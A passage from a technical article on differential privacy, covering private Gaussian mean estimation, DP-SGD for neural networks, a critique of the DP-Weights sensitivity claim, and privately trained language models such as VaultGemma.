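The posterior mean is then the average of the records, pulled towards the prior's centre, and a single corrupted record can move an average arbitrarily far. Chen and colleagues therefore try to estimate the average of the original records, before an imagined adversary corrupts some of them. They can do this because in Gaussian data no small group of records has an average far from the rest. An algorithm can search for a dataset that has this property and agrees with the corrupted one on most records. The original dataset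 also meets both conditions, and any two datasets that do have nearly the same average.

They prove that two algorithms achieve pure ε-differential privacy, but one is too slow for practical use. The table shows the size of each error for 100 parameters, 100,000 records, ε = 1 and a prior about as informative as the data, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Source of error | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
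| Estimating the mean, even without privacy | √(d/n) | 0.032 |
| Privacy, slow algorithm | d/(εn) | 0.001 |
| Privacy, fast algorithm | d^{3/4}/(ε^{1/2}n^{3/4}) + d/(εn) | 0.007 |

The slow algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while the fast one's grows polynomially. As the dataset grows, the ratio of the fast algorithm's total squared error to the best possible tends to 1, compared with 2 for a posterior draw.

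Chen and colleagues prove the same error rates for linear regression when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the noise variance is known, and the prior is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction.

They also give evidence that the gap between the fast and slow algorithms is real. Their argument uses the *low-degree framework*, a heuristic that counts a statistical problem as hard if no low-degree polynomial of the data can solve it. The framework has predicted the limits of fast algorithms well for many problems, but it has known exceptions and does not prove hardness. The hardness result also matches the fast algorithm's error only when the allowed failure probability is exponentially small. A fast algorithm that fails 1% of the time might have lower error, and the result does not cover (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

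Chen and colleagues criticise posterior sampling for relying on "very strong" assumptions about the prior and the log-likelihoods. They note that the true posterior is not private even for Gaussian means and linear regression. They add that alternatives such as noisy sufficient statistics have either no accuracy guarantees or guarantees that are uninformative when there are many parameters. For Gaussian means, their method also allows more than a single draw. The posterior's covariance depends only on the prior and the number of records, which are both public, so a private estimate of the posterior mean is enough to specify the whole posterior. Analysts can then draw from it any number of times without further privacy loss.

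These algorithms need no upper limit on the records' values, and they are private on every dataset, whether or not it is Gaussian. However, their accuracy depends on the data being Gaussian with a known covariance. A curator without a prior must also specify a radius R that contains the true mean, though the required number of records again depends on R only through its logarithm.

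## Can a finished neural network be made private by adding noise to its weights?

It can, but the only general bound on how far changing one record can move the weights requires so much noise that the network stops working. The earlier remedies relied on a convex loss, a short list of totals, or an easy way to count the swaps behind each answer, and neural networks have none of these. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, concluded that adding worst-case noise to the finished weights "would destroy the utility of the learned model". They add noise during training instead, and most private networks still use their method.

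### Why the weights have no useful sensitivity bound

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) trains a network starting from random weights. At each step it takes a batch of records, computes the *gradient* (the slope of the batch's average loss with respect to each weight), and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that loss.

Even a tiny network has distant sets of weights that fit equally well. Suppose a network with two weights, u and v, predicts y as u·v·x. The weights (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (100, 0.01) all give the same predictions. The point halfway between the first two is (0, 0), which predicts zero for every input, so the loss isn't convex. In a larger network, the 100 units of a hidden layer can be reordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways without changing the predictions.

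The path training takes determines which of these solutions it reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers on identical batches and slightly changed one copy during training. Changing a single weight at the start was enough for the two copies to reach different minima, with a rise in the loss along the straight line between them. Reordering the units to match the copies did not remove this rise.

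A swapped record can start the same process, because it changes the gradient of the first batch that contains it. All later gradients then come from slightly different weights, even in batches without that record. Kwok and colleagues found that the same change had a much smaller effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and that networks already trained on another task were far more stable. But these are measurements on ordinary data, and a sensitivity bound has to cover the worst case.

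One way to get a bound is to assume that gradients change by at most β for each unit that the weights move. Suppose every step uses all n records, the learning rate is η, and no record's gradient is longer than C. Each step then multiplies the gap between two neighbouring runs by at most 1 + ηβ, and the swapped record adds at most 2ηC/n. After T steps the gap is at most

$$\frac{2C}{n\beta}\Big[(1+\eta\beta)^T-1\Big].$$

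With a million records, C = 1, η = 0.001 and T = 10,000, this is 0.04 if β = 1, but more than 10³⁶ if β = 10. Ordinary networks have no useful limit on β. In the network with two weights and a squared-error loss, the curvature along u is proportional to v², so it grows as training increases v.

*Initialization Matters* finds similar growth for noisy training that doesn't limit the gradients. Its bound on the average privacy loss contains a term that grows exponentially with training time, although for short enough runs that term grows more slowly than training time.

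### What clipping alone guarantees

A curator can avoid the assumption about β by clipping every gradient to length C. One step then moves the weights by at most ηC, so after T steps each run is within ηCT of its starting point. Two runs that start from the same weights therefore end at most

$$2\eta CT$$

apart. For T = 10,000, η = 0.001 and C = 1, the limit is 20.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 4.2 times the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 20, that is 84 for every weight. A common rule sets the variance of the starting weights to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. With 1,000 inputs, a typical starting weight is about 0.045, so the noise is nearly 1,900 times as large.

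Noise of this size would ruin even a much simpler model. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for how often a logistic regression keeps its prediction after Gaussian noise is added to its parameters. If the original model assigns 99.3% probability to its predicted class for an input of length 1, a noise level of 84 leaves the prediction unchanged only 52% of the time.

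More data doesn't reduce the limit of 20, because the limit holds even if the curator replaces the entire dataset rather than one record. A lower learning rate or fewer steps would reduce it, but they would also reduce ηCT, the furthest that training can move the weights from their starting point. At ε = 1, the noise on each weight is 8.4 times that distance, whatever settings the curator chooses.

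### Adding noise at every step

The method of Abadi and colleagues is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, or DP-SGD. Each step works as follows.

1. Draw a random batch of about B records.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record and clip it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise, and divide by B.
4. Move the weights downhill by η times the result.

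The privacy proof treats the noisy weights after every step as public. Given those weights, training on either of two neighbouring datasets starts the next step from the same point, so the shared records have the same gradients. Only the swapped record's gradient can differ, by at most 2C, so the step can differ by at most 2ηC/B. A small early difference may still change later training, but only through the noisy weights already treated as public, so the proof just has to add up the privacy losses of the steps.

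With B = 1,000 and the other settings as before, the sensitivity of a step is 0.000002. For Gaussian noise, privacy depends only on the ratio of the sensitivity to the noise's standard deviation, and T releases with the same ratio reveal as much as one release with a ratio √T times larger. The next table compares the two methods when this overall ratio is 1.

| | Noise after training | Noise at every step |
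|---|---|---|
| Movement that the noise must hide | 20 | 0.000002 per step |
| Noise added each time | 20 | 0.0002 |
| Noise accumulated over 10,000 steps | 20 | 0.02 |

The accumulated noise is smaller by a factor of exactly B. The error in the final weights differs somewhat from this noise, because later gradients can correct or amplify earlier noise.

These figures assume the worst case, in which the swapped record appears in every batch. At ε = 1, the accumulated noise would be 0.084 per weight, still almost twice the size of a typical weight. Drawing the batches at random reduces the noise needed further, because an attacker can't tell which steps used the record. In an example from Abadi and colleagues for add-or-remove neighbours, training takes 10,000 steps, with batches of 1% of the data and noise of four times the clipping length. Their accounting method gives ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵.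 If every batch contained the record, the same noise would give an ε of about 418.

*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Massena and colleagues, 2023) lists three drawbacks of clipping: it biases the average gradient, computing a separate gradient for every record takes time and memory, and the curator has to search for a good value of C. The noise also makes individual predictions more arbitrary. Kulynych and colleagues retrained private models on the same data with fresh noise and found that stronger privacy made equally private models disagree more about the same person.

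According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), DP-SGD and variants with more elaborate update rules are still the standard approach for deep networks. Even Liu and colleagues, who proposed the product noise for finished estimates, add it to the gradients when they train neural networks.

### The DP-Weights claim

DP-SGD requires the curator to choose the noise before training. If the noise turns out to be too large or too small, the curator has to train again. Zagardo (2024), in *Too Good to be True?*, proposes *DP-Weights*, which trains the network once with clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the finished weights. The paper claims a mathematical proof of (ε, δ)-differential privacy, based on the sensitivity

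$$\Delta_W=\frac{E\,\eta\,C}{N\,B},$$

where E is the number of passes through the data and N is the number of records. Zagardo tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with N = 1,000, η = 0.00005 and C = 1. With ten passes and batches of ten, the formula gives 0.00000005.

The proof states this formula in its first step without deriving it, then assumes that neighbouring datasets produce weights that differ by at most Δ_W. The remaining steps concern only the noise.

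The formula is wrong even when later gradients don't diverge. Suppose a record's loss is w or −w for a single weight w, so its slope never changes. The record appears in one batch per pass and moves the weight by ηC/B each time. Over E passes, it moves the weight by EηC/B in total, which is N times the formula's value. Swapping w for −w doubles this, to 0.0001. The formula's extra division by N is unjustified because averaging over a batch divides a record's gradient only by B.

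Once later gradients can diverge, the only general limit on sensitivity is 2ηCT. Ten passes over the data in batches of ten take 1,000 steps, so the limit is 0.1, which is two million times the formula's value.

DP-Weights also adds a second term, 0.00976 / ε^0.078, to the noise level. Zagardo chose these two constants by matching how well DP-Weights and DP-SGD models predict text, so they have no connection to sensitivity. At ε = 1, this term is about 37,000 times as large as the part that comes from the formula. Raising ε from 1 to 1,000, which should make the guarantee meaningless, reduces the noise by only about 40%.

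The extra noise is enough to hide the swap in the linear example, but it doesn't make the general claim true. A model with a single weight w that starts at zero is a counterexample. For 999 of the records, the loss near zero is 1 − |w|, so training pushes w further in the direction it has already moved, and doesn't change it if it is exactly zero. The remaining record, which is the one swapped, has loss −w or w and is in the first batch. That batch moves w slightly to the right or to the left, and every later batch pushes it further the same way.

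After 1,000 steps, w is about 0.05 in one case and −0.05 in the other. The DP-Weights noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.0098. An observer who guesses the last record from the sign of the published weight is wrong less than once in a million times, whereas ε = 1 requires an error rate of at least 27%. Because of the bound of 0.1, this noise still provides some guarantee, with ε ≈ 100 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

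Zagardo reports two further checks, a simulation and a run of an automated theorem prover. Both place the two neighbouring weights exactly Δ_W apart and then test the effect of the noise. Neither trains a network on neighbouring datasets, so neither can detect an error in Δ_W.

### What the membership tests can show

Zagardo also tried *membership inference*, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data. The attack compared the model's confidence on the 1,000 training records with its confidence on 1,000 others. The next table gives the chance that the model was more confident on a random training record than on a random outside record, so 0.5 means the attack did no better than guessing. The figures for the two noisy methods are averages over values of ε from 1 to 1,000.

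| Batch size | No noise | DP-Weights | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The noise clearly weakened this attack at the two smaller batch sizes, though less than DP-SGD did. It also damaged the model more than DP-SGD did. With batches of five, *perplexity* on unseen text (a measure of prediction error) was 7.9 for DP-Weights, 3.9 for DP-SGD and 4.0 without noise.

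As with Heller and Fetaya's attack on clipped training, a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is private. In the last row, with batches of 50, the attack on the model without noise did no better than guessing, yet that model has no privacy guarantee. The attack used one simple score and averaged over ordinary records, so it could miss a record with an unusual effect on training, and a better method might succeed where it failed.

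The tests also can't establish that DP-Weights and DP-SGD are equally private. Zagardo found no significant difference between them on several measures, but the experiment may have been too small to detect one. On the measure in the table, DP-SGD did significantly better. Zagardo also warns that DP-Weights may not protect data as well as other private training methods, and that its formula doesn't handle batch size correctly in practice.

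### Networks with bounded gradients

Another approach is to design the network so that its gradients can't be large. Béthune and colleagues do this with *Lipschitz networks*, in which each layer can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor K. After each training step, the program adjusts the weights to keep the layers within this limit.

The gradient bound follows from two passes through the layers. The forward pass starts from the largest allowed input and computes how large each layer's output can be. The backward pass starts from the steepest possible slope of the loss and computes how much each layer can enlarge it. Multiplying the two results bounds each layer's gradient for every possible record.

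The limit is useful only if K is close to 1. With 50 layers, K = 1.1 multiplies the bound by about 117, and K = 2 multiplies it by about 10¹⁵. If K is well below 1, the signal dies out before the last layer, and training hardly works. At K = 1 and without bias terms, the bound grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

Bounding the gradient this way replaces clipping, so it avoids clipping's bias and the need to compute a separate gradient for every record. Béthune and colleagues still add noise at every step. A bounded gradient limits how far the weights can move in one step, but these networks lack the guaranteed curvature of the convex case, so the weights from two runs on datasets that differ in one record can still drift apart.

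Restricting the layers also doesn't limit the finished weights tightly enough. With K = 1, two allowed sets of weights for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs can be 63 apart. For that layer alone, this is a weaker limit than the 20 from clipping.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a billion-parameter language model trained entirely with DP-SGD, the largest open-weight model of this kind when it was released. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credits the same team with the first billion-parameter language model trained privately from scratch. Researchers were still using the model to study private pretraining in September 2026.

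The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where neighbouring datasets differ in whether one sequence contributes to training. The training data contain 13 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), enough to fill about 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences. If one sequence is instead swapped for another, the guaranteed ε doubles to 4 and δ rises about eightfold.

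Training took 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences. Such large batches are necessary because the noise affects all billion parameters at once. The average gradient can't be longer than the clipping length C, and at this batch size the noise in it has a length of about 4% of C. With batches of 1,000 and the same noise in the sum, the noise in the average would be about 19 times C.

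The privacy guarantee depends just as much on choosing batches at random. A typical sequence appears in only about four of the 100,000 batches. If an attacker knew that the sequence was in all of them, the same noise would give an ε above 130,000.

The table compares the model's accuracy with that of two models trained without privacy, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's older GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
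|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence's ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The VaultGemma team describes the model as comparable to non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

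The loss of factual knowledge also appears in longer answers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured accuracy with FactScore, the share of statements in a generated text that a reference source supports. VaultGemma averaged 43% on AI topics and 40% on science topics, compared with 52% and 50% for Gemma 3.

*VaultGemma* tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The test detected no exact or near-exact copies, whereas all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy produced some. Like the membership tests, this result supports the privacy guarantee but can't prove it.

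Many projects apply differential privacy only to *fine-tuning*, which continues the training of an existing model on new data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* does this with a code completion model. Fine-tuning lets developers start from a more capable model, but the guarantee covers only the new data. The original model may already have memorised personal information, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase it.

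Even when the guarantee covers all the training data, it applies to sequences, not people. The *VaultGemma* team sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate sequence. For a short document repeated seven times, the guaranteed ε is 14, which allows a probability to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. The guarantee is even weaker for someone whose details appear in many different documents.
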